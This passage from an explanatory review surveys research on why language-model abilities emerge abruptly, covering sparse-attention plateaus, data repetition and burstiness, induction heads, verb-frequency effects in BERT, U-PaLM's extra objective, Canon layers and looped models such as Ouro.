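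At the start of training, the model spreads its attention almost evenly across the tokens. With 512 tokens, the relevant one gets about 0.2% of the attention, and the others mostly add noise. The model also has to learn output weights, the parameters that turn the attended tokens into a prediction. These improve slowly because so little of their input is relevant. Sharper attention would help them improve faster, but attending to the right token hardly improves the prediction until the output weights are at least partly correct.

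However, the output weights improve slightly. Attending to the relevant token then begins to lower the loss, so that token's share of attention grows, which gives the output weights a clearer signal. From then on, improvements in attention and in the output weights speed each other up, and the loss falls sharply after a long plateau.

### A toy model with two variables

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out how long the plateau lasts in a deliberately simple case. The input is a sequence of *T* tokens, each a list of *d* random numbers, and the correct answer depends only on the last token:

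answer = *W*_true × *x*_*T*

*W*_true is a fixed table of numbers that the model has to learn. The model has its own table, *W*, and one attention score for each position. It averages the tokens, weighted by their shares of attention, and multiplies the result by *W*. Unlike in a real transformer, a token's content does not affect how much attention it receives.

If attention starts out even and *W* starts at zero, two variables describe the whole of training. One is *w*, which measures how far *W* has moved towards *W*_true. The other is Δ*a*, the gap between the last token's attention score and everyone else's. The last token's share of attention is

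*α* = 1 / (1 + (*T* − 1) × e^(−Δ*a*))

which equals 1/*T* when Δ*a* is zero. Near the start of training, for large *T* and *d*, the variables change at these rates:

rate of *w* ≈ (1 + Δ*a*) / (√*d* × *T*)

rate of Δ*a* ≈ *w* / (√*d* × *T*)

Both variables start at zero, so at first only *w* grows. Once *w* is above zero, Δ*a* grows too, and both speed up. A longer input or a larger *d* slows both by the same factor, √*d* × *T*.

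Zucchet and colleagues also simulated inputs in which the relevant token appears *B* times. Its copies together start with *B* times as much attention, so the pattern to learn is less sparse. The simulations fit this law almost perfectly:

plateau ≈ 1.51 × *T*^0.99 × *B*^(−0.99) × *d*^0.49

| Input length *T* | Dimension *d* | Copies *B* | Plateau (units of simulated time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 1 | 5,600 |
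| 512 | 64 | 4 | 1,400 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 1 | 11,100 |
| 512 | 256 | 1 | 11,000 |

With four copies of the relevant token, the ability appears in about a quarter of the time. For this fit, the team held the length *T* at 4,096 and assumed that only the ratio *T*/*B* matters, but separate simulations that varied *T* without repetition support nearly the same dependence on length.

The two rate equations get the factor √*d* × *T* right but overestimate the length of the plateau. For the first row of the table, they give about 18,000 units. The estimate is too long because the equations leave out the exponential in the formula for *α*, and this exponential makes attention grow faster and faster. While *α* is still small, it is about e^(Δ*a*)/*T*, and the rates become e^(Δ*a*)/(√*d* × *T*) for *w* and *w* × e^(Δ*a*)/(√*d* × *T*) for Δ*a*. Dividing the second rate by the first gives Δ*a* = *w*²/2,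 and integrating gives a plateau of √(π/2) × √*d* × *T*, or about 5,100 units, which is close to the simulated value. The exponential is therefore a large part of why the transition is so abrupt.

### Repeating the same content across examples

Text also repeats itself across documents. A web crawl contains a famous person's biography many times and most people's once or never. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues used a single relevant token per input, but with probability *p* they replaced it with one particular token that recurs throughout training. The plateau then follows

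plateau ≈ 2.15 × (√*d* × *T* / √(*p*²*d* + (1 − *p*)²))^1.02

Without repetition, the lower square root equals 1. If *p* is 1, it equals √*d* and cancels the effect of dimension completely. The formula implies these speed-ups over training without repetition:

| Probability of the repeated token | *d* = 64 | *d* = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.1 | 1.2× | 3.4× |
| 0.25 | 2.2× | 8.4× |
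| 0.5 | 4.1× | 17× |

The speed-up also holds on test inputs that never contain the repeated token. The model quickly learns the part of *W* that handles this token, which is enough to make attending to the last position useful. Sharper attention then helps the model learn the rest of *W*.

Late in training, this kind of repetition makes the model learn more slowly than varied data would, because fewer examples train the rest of *W*. It can also make more realistic models overfit, so that they do well on the repeated material but fail on new inputs. Still, the benefit extends beyond toy models. Zucchet and colleagues cite Charton and Kempe (2024), who found that transformers learned some arithmetic tasks much sooner when a subset of the examples recurred more often than the others.

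### From the toy model to transformers

A real transformer works out its attention from the content and position of the tokens, so the same laws need not hold. Zucchet and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant token could be anywhere and carried a marker. The loss again stayed flat and then dropped. The fitted law was

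plateau ≈ 0.76 × *d*^1.29 × *T*^0.80 × *B*^(−0.80)

They then turned to associative recall, a standard test of in-context learning. The model reads a list of paired tokens, such as A–X, U–R and Z–Y, followed by the first token of one pair, such as Z. It has to answer with that token's partner, Y. The pairings change with every input, so memorising them doesn't help.

Transformers usually solve this task with an induction head, a circuit that needs two attention layers. The earlier layer records, at each token, which token came before it. The later layer finds the place where the current token occurred before and copies what followed. Both steps require sparse attention. The time until a four-layer transformer reached 5% accuracy followed

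plateau ≈ 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

The three laws agree on the direction of each effect but not on its size:

| Change | Toy model | Two-layer transformer | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input twice as long | 2.0× longer plateau | 1.7× | 4.8× |
| Dimension or vocabulary twice as large | 1.4× | 2.4× | 1.7× |

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that length matters so much in associative recall because the model must jointly learn two sparse patterns, each of which adds to the exponent. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, where they prove that the time until an induction head forms in a simplified two-layer transformer grows with the square of the context length. This exponent of 2 is close to the measured 2.25, although the proof assumes plain gradient descent and the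 experiments used Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

On the regression task, replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made the plateau almost 100 times as long in the hardest cases and raised the exponent on *T* from 0.57 to 1.07. Fixing the relevant token's position, so that the model could learn where to look instead of what to look for, halved the exponent to about 0.3. These exponents are therefore a poor guide to other models, although the direction of the effects is consistent.

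Repetition also helped in associative recall. On test inputs without repetition, the ability appeared up to four times sooner when the training inputs repeated the relevant pair, and up to twice as soon when two tokens were queried more often than the others. But the model learned shortcuts when repetition was heavy. If the relevant pair occurs several times in the list, the model can answer with the most common second member, which works in training but fails when every pair occurs once.

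### Bursts and rare items favour in-context learning

During training, a model can often get the right answer either by using the context or by remembering the answer. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which of these a model learns. They used images of handwritten characters, in 1,623 classes from many alphabets, because these made it easy to control how often each class appeared.

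Each training input contained eight characters with their labels, followed by a character for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In some inputs, called "bursty", the final character also appeared three times among the eight, so the model could copy its label from there instead.

The team then tested the two strategies separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model four examples each of two characters it had never seen, with one character randomly assigned the label 0 and the other 1, and asked it to label another example of one of them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. To test memory, they asked the model to label a character it had seen in training but that did not appear in the context.

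Training on burstier inputs or on more classes, which makes each class rarer, improved in-context learning and worsened memory. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes. With few classes, the model sees each one often enough to memorise its label, and without bursts, the context rarely contains the answer. In some runs, in-context learning appeared and then faded as the model came to rely on memory, so testing only at the end of training could miss the ability.

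Natural language combines the two strategies by having a few very common words and many rare ones. It roughly follows Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^*s*, with *s* close to 1. Chan and colleagues varied *s* for their characters. When all classes were equally common (*s* = 0), the model learned in context and memorised nothing. As *s* rose, it memorised the common classes and gradually lost the in-context ability. At *s* = 1 it did well at both, though it never memorised the rare classes. They note that the best value of *s* might differ in other training set-ups.

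Azizian and Hasan's theory in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) predicts that training distributions with many rare cases help a model pick the right task when conditions change, but make it generalise less well, especially when training data is scarce.

The transformer in the comparison below learned to match labels to handwritten characters with only about 830,000 parameters. This skill is far narrower than GPT-3's, but the result shows that learning from examples in the input does not in itself require a large model.

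Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on the same data. These networks read one item at a time and keep a running summary instead of looking back at earlier items. The team tested a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, which has gates that control what the summary keeps. Each had a 2-layer and a 12-layer version, with 15 combinations of training settings per version. None of them ever beat chance at in-context learning, while transformers did. The recurrent networks were no better at memorising either, so their failure was not simply a result of memorising instead.

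The data and the architecture were therefore both necessary in this experiment. The 12-layer LSTM had about a quarter fewer parameters than the 12-layer transformer, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a complete failure. The experiment tested only two older recurrent designs, so it provides little evidence about newer ones.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that, for simplified transformers, data statistics affect the competition between memory and in-context learning. But when several in-context circuits could solve the same task, the initial parameters determined which one formed. So the training text may favour a type of solution without determining exactly what the model learns.

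### Word frequency and grammatical rules

A model may also learn a rule and still fail to apply it to a word that was rare in its training data. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model chooses the verb form that matches its subject, such as "adds" for a singular subject and "add" for a plural one.

One study trained BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words from the text on both sides, from scratch on Wikipedia. On natural sentences, BERT chose the wrong verb form 3.3% of the time when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 8.8% when they had not. A model that had only memorised pairs would have been wrong about half the time on new ones, so BERT had learned something like a general rule.

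To isolate the effect of frequency, the researchers removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs. They then put back enough sentences for each verb form to occur *n* times, and trained a separate model for each of nine values of *n* from 1 to 10,000. The model's size stayed the same, and the total amount of text changed by less than 1%. Errors fell steadily as *n* rose. Results from a classifier trained on BERT's internal activity suggest that BERT needed between 10 and 100 examples of a verb before it reliably represented the form as singular or plural, and that most errors on rare verbs occurred because it had not yet learned this.

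A different problem arose when one form of a verb was much more common than the other. "Combat," for example, appears 102 times as often as "combats" in the training text, partly because it is also a noun. When the team held one form's frequency constant and made the other more common, errors on the first form rose. The classifier could still identify whether the verb was singular or plural, so BERT was choosing the more common form even though it had the information needed to get it right.

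Renduchintala and Bhatia's finding fits this pattern, since their 30 sentences fall within the range of 10 to 100. A larger training set contains more examples of every rare word, so an ability that seems to need more training in general might need only a few dozen more examples of the right kind. However, these experiments compare finished models and do not track when each ability appeared.

### Does repetition matter in real pre-training?

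Natural text often repeats names and phrases, and the theory predicts that more repetition makes induction heads form sooner. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on ordinary web text. They trained models with 50M to 350M parameters on 1 billion tokens each, and also examined Pythia models with up to 7B parameters.

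Two training settings predicted the timing closely: the batch size and the context length, which is the number of tokens the model reads at once. The number of training tokens before induction heads appeared was about

574,000 × (batch size)^0.63 × (context length)^0.38

With a context of 1,024 tokens and a batch size of 16, this puts the ability's appearance at about 2,800 training steps, or 46 million tokens. With a batch size of 512, it puts it at 780 steps, or about 410 million tokens. Larger batches therefore make the ability appear after fewer steps but more tokens. Model size made no significant difference.

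With longer contexts, induction heads formed in fewer steps but took more tokens. Doubling the context cut the number of steps by about 35% and raised the number of tokens by about 30%. The result in steps alone appears to contradict what Zucchet and colleagues found. Aoyama and colleagues explain that in real text, a longer context provides more tokens per step and more repeated phrases, but also more irrelevant tokens to search through.

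To isolate the effect of repetition, one experiment varied the share of passages containing a repeated pair of adjacent tokens while holding batch size and context length fixed. More repetition made the induction heads stronger but did not significantly change when they appeared. This is limited evidence against a large effect on timing. The correlation between repetition and timing was −0.64, in the predicted direction, and its *p*-value of 0.12 implies only about seven runs. The analysis also left out the run with 30% repetitive passages because no induction heads had formed by the end, although a very long delay would produce the same result.

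Repetition clearly affected whether induction heads formed at all in 60 further models trained on artificial text based on real word-pair statistics. The researchers separated how often a token recurs from how reliably the same token follows it. Induction heads formed when 10% of positions repeated the first token of an earlier pair and the same second token followed 30% of the time. They did not form when the figures were 30% and 10%, although the number of fully repeated pairs was the same. Copying does little to improve a model's predictions when repeats are unreliable.

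Copying is only part of in-context learning. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in language models and suggested that many other in-context abilities begin when these heads form. If so, repetition in the text would matter for all of these abilities.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two 1B models on the Pile, a large public collection of text. To remove the training signal for copying from one model, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier repeat, which was 31.7% of all tokens. This model's accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, at least over the first 5,000 steps.

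The team then gave both models 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after two examples with other countries. The ability appeared at about the same time in both models. By the end of training, the model with less copying averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the examples in the prompt never contained the correct answer, the model with less copying did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%.

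These scores are low, and the main comparison used one random seed per model, although a comparison at 2.8B parameters gave similar results. The altered model also still developed some weak induction heads. But if repetition determined when in-context learning in general appears, removing so much of the reward for copying should have noticeably delayed progress on the other tasks.

### From timing to size

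Apparent size thresholds depend partly on how long developers train their models. In the toy model with *T* = 512 and *d* = 64, a run that ends after 3,000 time units fails if the relevant token appears once and succeeds if it appears four times. If small models fail because training ends too soon, then text that lets them learn the ability faster could lower the apparent size threshold, as longer training would.

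However, the experiments give little reason to think that larger models get through the plateau faster. In Zucchet and colleagues' transformers, doubling the number of layers lengthened the plateau by about 4% and doubling the number of heads by about 12%, though the team did not retune the learning rate for each size. Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of size between 50M and 7B parameters. Neither result explains why GPT-3 13B could do some three-digit addition when the 6.7B model, trained on the same number of tokens, could not. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that sharp transitions at large scale could come from longer training, greater capacity or an interaction between the two.

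Induction heads also form too early in training to explain many differences between finished models. Estimates of when they form range from 64 million to 3 billion training tokens. That is at most 1% of what GPT-3 processed, so even if they had formed several times later, they would still have appeared long before its training ended. For a rarer skill with a longer plateau, a small model's training could end before the skill appears. Predicting when such a skill would appear requires its *T*, *d* and *B*, and it is not obvious how to measure these in natural text.

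## Can a different architecture or training objective bring abilities earlier?

GPT-3's failure on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows why it is risky to attribute a failure to a model's design too quickly. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design or its training objective was the cause. Chinchilla also failed, but PaLM 540B succeeded with the same design. Wei and colleagues add that GPT-3 scored about 55% on the development questions, slightly better than guessing, when the prompt contained several examples. That advantage disappeared on the official test set and did not seem to come from scale.

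PaLM 540B took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3, so its success doesn't show that a left-to-right design suits the task. A fairer test would keep the model and training text the same and change only the objective.

### A short extra stage for PaLM

Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) came close to such a test in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*. They took trained PaLM models with 8B, 62B and 540B parameters and trained them a little further on a mixture of objectives to produce U-PaLM. In half of the new examples, the model continued a passage from its opening, and in the other half it filled gaps. In some gap-filling examples, the gaps averaged three tokens and covered 15% of the text, while in others they averaged 32 tokens or covered up to half of it. When processing each input token, U-PaLM could also use the input tokens on both sides, whereas PaLM could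 use only the earlier ones.

The extra stage used about 1.3 billion tokens for the 540B model, or 0.16% of the original training, and added about 1% to the compute for the 62B model. The text came from PaLM's training mixture, so new content cannot explain the results.

Tay and colleagues then tested the models on 21 BIG-Bench tasks. U-PaLM 540B did better than PaLM 540B on 19 of them:

| Task | PaLM 540B | U-PaLM 540B |
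|---|---|---|
| Whether a list of moves leads back to the start | 55.3% | 67.0% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 69.1% | 86.1% |
| Naming a shape from its coordinates | 44.0% | 49.3% |
| Checking a claim against evidence | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| English proverbs | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| Logical sequences | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Average of all 21 tasks | 64.3% | 67.7% |

The smaller models' results matter more for early emergence. On checking claims, spotting the odd metaphor and one test of common sense, PaLM's scores rose sharply only at 540B parameters, while U-PaLM's did so at 62B. U-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 540B on two other tasks, following a series of moves and naming shapes. Both families were trained on about 780 billion tokens, so the 8B model succeeded early on these two tasks, with about 67 times fewer parameters and 67 times less compute.

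U-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 540B at following moves, but this is less impressive than it sounds because PaLM 540B's 55.3% on this yes-or-no task was close to chance.

The choice of tasks also favours U-PaLM. Tay and colleagues picked tasks on which PaLM stayed flat at 8B and 62B, or on which even PaLM 540B struggled. Some low scores were probably due to chance, so a retrained model would tend to score higher whatever its new objective. On four ordinary commonsense tests, the 62B model's average rose only from 80.5% to 80.7%.

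On a broader set of 26 language tasks, a 540B model that switched to the new objectives after 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations matched the average score that PaLM reached after 2.5 × 10²⁴. This is good evidence that the new objectives reduce the compute needed, although the comparison is with PaLM's own training curve. A stricter control would give PaLM the same short extra stage under its old objective, because lowering the learning rate at the end of training can improve a model by itself.

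U-PaLM gained a new objective and two-way attention together, so it is also unclear which change mattered. Tay and colleagues think two-way attention helps with tasks such as following moves, where the model must consider the whole input at once. Brown and colleagues had suggested a similar remedy for GPT-3. Two-way attention now looks like a reasonable way to lower the scale at which an ability appears, even though PaLM later passed the Word in Context test without it.

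### Larger models learn attention patterns sooner

Two-way attention changes which tokens a model can use, but the model still has to learn which of them are relevant. Its loss can stay flat for a long time before it does. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, tested how size and architecture affect this learning.

They began with Pythia models of 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Each test was a single prompt that required the model to repeat an earlier string, complete a word seen earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people received something. They dated each ability to the first saved checkpoint where the correct token was the model's most probable answer.

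Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, depending on the seed, while all ten models at both 160M and 410M did. A single run can therefore be misleading about whether a model is large enough to learn a task. Larger models also learned the tasks after fewer steps on average.

"Sooner" here means after fewer training steps. A 410M model uses about 29 times as much compute per step as a 14M model, so it could learn a task in far fewer steps and still need more compute. The larger Pythia models also have more layers and attention heads, so the effects of these differences can't be separated from the effect of parameter count in this comparison.

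To find out what changed when an ability appeared, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the earlier model with one head's attention weights replaced by those from the later model, and repeated this for every head. They then replaced the attention weights of the 16 heads with the largest effect on the correct token's probability, all at once. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. For repeating a string, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that found the token to copy.

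The experiment shows that attention was the main thing missing just before the ability appeared. But later checkpoints are only 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the rest of the earlier model was nearly ready. Copying attention patterns into a model from far earlier in training might achieve much less. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. The important heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads, so the mechanism is partly shared between prompts.

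Aoyama and colleagues, by contrast, found that model size did not significantly affect when induction heads formed. The two results may be compatible, because Aoyama and colleagues' smallest models had 50M parameters, while much of the unreliability in the Pythia experiments occurred in smaller ones. A complete task can also require several heads to work together, and this may take longer to develop than a single induction head.

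### More heads, more layers or no attention at all

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built two artificial tasks for which they knew it. In the linear map task, the model reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The three input bits differ from one output bit to another but stay the same throughout training.

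The cellular automata task uses rows of coloured cells. One of up to 256 rules determines each cell's colour from three neighbouring cells in the row above. The model has to learn which cells to attend to and also infer the rule from the earlier rows.

Both tasks became much harder as the rows grew longer. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress on the automata in 10,000 steps. But when the researchers pushed its attention towards the correct cells, it began to learn after about 100 steps. The small network had enough parameters for the task, but without this guidance it could not learn the right attention pattern within 10,000 steps.

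More attention heads helped on both tasks. To rule out the effect of a larger model, the researchers kept the width at 128 and divided it among 1 to 128 heads. With 128 heads of width 1, the model learned the linear map quickly but the automata slowly, probably because each head had too little room to carry information about the automaton's rule. Dividing a fixed width among more heads can make an ability appear after fewer training steps without adding parameters.

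Zucchet and colleagues had found a small effect in the opposite direction, where doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12%. The difference may come from the tasks. The linear map requires a separate pattern for each of its 16 outputs, so different heads can learn different patterns, while their model had to find only one relevant token.

A one-layer model could learn the linear map, but models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it within 10,000 steps. On automata with 64 possible rules, however, each additional layer helped. A deeper model therefore does not always learn faster, even if it can represent more functions.

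The team also replaced attention. MLP-Mixer combines positions using the same learned weights for every input. It learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer but did worse on the automata. Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV, which condense earlier tokens into a running memory, did worse than the transformer on both tasks.

MLP-Mixer's advantage probably has little to do with ordinary language. Its fixed table is ideal for the linear map, where the relevant positions never change, but the word that matters in a sentence could be almost anywhere. The results for Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV seem more relevant, because they agree with Chan and colleagues' finding that older recurrent networks failed at in-context learning. But these models were small and the tasks artificial, and the researchers caution that content-dependent patterns may behave differently.

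### A cheaper route to neighbouring tokens

A transformer uses attention even to find the token immediately before the current one. Canon layers provide this information directly. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), in its Part 4.1, introduced them as a small addition to almost any sequence model. At each position *t*, a Canon layer adds a weighted sum of the current token's internal values and those of the three tokens before it:

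*h*′(*t*) = *h*(*t*) + *w*₀*h*(*t*) + *w*₁*h*(*t*−1) + *w*₂*h*(*t*−2) + *w*₃*h*(*t*−3)

Here *h*(*t*) is the list of numbers that represents token *t*, and each *w* is a list of learned weights, one per number. In principle, this could take over the first half of an induction head's work, which is to record the previous token.

Canon layers let models reason more deeply on synthetic tasks, in some cases twice as deeply. They also made a transformer without position encoding perform as well as one with a standard encoding. At a more realistic scale, with 1.3B-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, noise hid most differences between architectures.

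Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, repeated the comparison with ten to twenty times as many tokens. The plain and modified Llama models had the same training text, order of examples, seed and shape, and each ran at two learning rates. The better results on MMLU and on the average of 13 standard tests were:

| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU, plain | MMLU, Canon | 13 tests, plain | 13 tests, Canon |
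|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 1T | 44.5% | 47.0% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| 1.3B | 2T | 45.5% | 46.8% | 57.7% | 58.7% |
| 3B | 1T | 53.2% | 56.1% | 62.3% | 63.8% |
| 8B | 1T | 60.6% | 62.4% | 66.9% | 67.7% |

The layers added at most 0.15% to the number of parameters. At 8B, the modified model reached the same MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens. An improved implementation of the layers made each step only 2% to 3% slower, so most of the reduction in tokens is also a reduction in compute.

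A 1.3B model with Canon layers scores about as well on MMLU as a plain 1.7B model would, and a 3B model with Canon layers about as well as a plain 4.4B model, based on a rough interpolation between the plain models. These gains are useful but far smaller than the 40-fold difference in size between Chinchilla and the best model in the Raspberry Pi test.

Allen-Zhu also reports that the modified 8B model matches Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with one-fifteenth of the training tokens. Canon layers can explain little of that reduction, since the 8B model without them scored within a point of the modified one on the 13 tests. The training text, much of it rewritten by language models, is a more likely explanation.

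The controlled comparison has two weaknesses. The modified models also used a weaker position encoding, so the gain can only be attributed to the full set of changes. Each learning rate also had only one run, because an 8B run cost about $100,000. But the worst modified run beat the best unmodified run on the 13-test average in all four settings, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

All of these models were already well above chance on MMLU, so the comparison provides little evidence about an emergence threshold. Allen-Zhu's two-hop test is closer to a test of one. The prompt gives three people's birth years, followed by statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group, and guessing scores 33.3%. No model reliably beat chance. The 8B transformers scored about 50% on the shortest prompts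 but lost most of their lead over chance when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

Standard test scores also did not show a weakness in models with a fixed amount of memory for earlier text. Allen-Zhu trained three such models, Mamba2 and improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. A transformer's attention, by contrast, can return to any earlier token. With Canon layers, gated linear attention beat both versions of Llama on standard tests at every size. But none of the three models could reliably retrieve a birth year from 500 tokens of text, and all did worse at this than transformers of the same size. A different architecture can therefore bring one ability earlier and delay another.

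### Depth without more parameters

Canon layers hardly change a model's size or compute. Other designs change how the two are related, which makes "smaller" ambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model's total parameters determine how much storage it needs, while its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, determine most of the compute.

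Wei and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models have more parameters than dense models for the same compute. Suppose one has 30B parameters in total, with 3B active for each token. If it can do a task that a 3B dense model trained on the same text cannot, the ability has appeared at lower compute than a larger dense model would need, but not necessarily at a smaller total size. Testing for an advantage in both compute and total size would require comparing it with two dense models, one with 3B parameters and one with 30B.

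Looped models reuse the same layers, which increases depth and compute but not the number of parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared each looped model with two ordinary ones. One had the same number of parameters but ran through its layers only once, and the other had the same depth and compute but separate parameters for every layer.

Researchers trained small models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing out any steps. With 32 numbers, a one-layer model got nothing right and a 12-layer model got everything right. A model that ran a single layer 12 times scored 99.6%, with a twelfth of the 12-layer model's layer parameters. On artificial math problems, a single layer scored 24.5% when run once and 73.2% when run eight times, the same as an eight-layer model. Both tasks depended more on depth than on parameter count.

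The team then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. The full model had 24 layers and 1B parameters:

| Layers stored | Passes | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Math word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 | 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
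| 4 | 1 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

At equal parameter counts, looping improved results on everything tested. The model that ran four layers six times scored 24.8 on math problems, while the same four layers run once scored 9.7. However, looping six times took six times as much layer compute, so any ability the model gained came early only relative to its number of stored parameters.

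At equal compute, the four-layer looped model answered far fewer questions from memory than the 24-layer model, but did better on simple reasoning. The reasoning test included chains of assignments, where a model might be told that *a* is 1, *b* is 2, *c* equals *a* and *d* equals *b*, and then have to give *d*. This requires combining statements in the prompt, and knowing more facts doesn't help.

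Saunshi and colleagues compared looped and ordinary models at equal loss by plotting scores against loss as training progressed. The two followed nearly the same line on questions answered from memory, but the looped models scored higher at the same loss on math problems and questions about a given text. Du and colleagues' rule that equal loss means equal performance therefore holds less well when the architecture changes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that architecture had little effect on a similar relationship, but they did not test looped models.

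### Can a new objective have the same effect?

Saunshi and colleagues also tried to get the benefits of looping in an ordinary model. They kept all 24 layers separate but added a term to the training objective that encouraged successive blocks of layers to have similar parameters. With blocks of four layers, scores rose from 29.3 to 36.4 on math problems and from 47.5 to 57.2 on simple reasoning. Perplexity hardly changed, going from 7.40 to 7.38.

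The two models had the same size and training text and reached nearly the same loss, and the extra term should add little compute, so the change in objective seems to have improved reasoning without an increase in scale. Some of the gain could be noise, because a weaker version of the same term lowered the simple reasoning score to 42.5. Repeating the runs with several seeds would show how much these scores normally vary. The comparison also covers only one model size, so we don't know whether the new objective would let a smaller model rise above chance.

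### Looping at a practical scale

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models called Ouro, with 1.4B and 2.6B parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The final models make four passes through their layers. Zhu and colleagues compared the smaller one with several open models, including two of Alibaba's:

| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
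|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 7.7T | 36T | 36T |
| Approximate training compute (operations) | 3.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 67.4% | 62.5% | 73.2% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 71.0% | 53.5% | 71.0% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 70.3% | 72.9% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 82.4% | 25.8% | 59.6% |

The compute figures are estimated with the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, counting every pass. Ouro made eight passes for its first 3 trillion tokens, then the team switched to four because of instability. By this estimate, Ouro 1.4B and Qwen3 1.7B took about the same compute to train, and Ouro did better on all 12 tests in the comparison.

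Zhu and colleagues conclude that their Ouro models match ordinary ones two to three times their size. But the models' training text differed too. Ouro's last training stage included about 90 billion tokens from more than 20 collections of questions and worked answers, and an earlier stage of 1.4 trillion tokens also emphasised mathematics and code. This could account for much of its lead on math problems. The scores are also somewhat suspect, because in the same evaluation Google's Gemma3 1B solved 41% of the MATH problems but only 2% of the much easier ones in GSM8K. The format of prompts or answers therefore probably affected some models' results.

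Ouro stores only 1.4B parameters, but running each token through them four times takes about as much compute as one pass through 5.6B parameters, which is more than Qwen3 4B needs. The model can use less compute by stopping early on easy tokens. With an average of 2.5 passes, it scored about 66% on MMLU, just over one percentage point below its score with four.

Ouro 1.4B scored 41.2% on MMLU after one pass through its layers and 67.5% after four. The one-pass score is not a fair substitute for an ordinary model's score, because Ouro was trained for repeated passes. An ordinary 1.4B model trained on the same text might score much higher than 41.2%. Ouro's score fell to 64.5% after eight passes, which was more than it used in training.

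### More steps do not store more facts

Zhu and colleagues used small models and artificial data to test what looping improves. They first generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, each with a gender, birth date, university, subject and employer. Because these details were random, the team could calculate how much information a model had memorised. Models with 1M to 40M parameters stored about two bits per parameter, whether they made one pass through their layers or four.

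This fits Li's finding that newer models recall hardly more facts than older ones of the same size. It also probably explains why Ouro 1.4B matched Qwen3 4B on BBH but trailed it on MMLU. MMLU requires many facts, and a model with fewer parameters has less room to store them.

A second task required little memorisation but many steps. The model had to work out nested sums and products and give the remainder after division by 23, without writing anything down. The scores on expressions with 24 operations were:

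| Layers stored | One pass | Looped to a depth of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 34.8% | – |

The looped models all took about the same compute as the ordinary 12-layer model, but those with two or three layers did far better. Depth alone cannot explain this, since the depth was equal. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reusing layers makes a repeated procedure easier to learn, because the model has to learn it only once instead of separately in each layer that uses it, as an ordinary model must.

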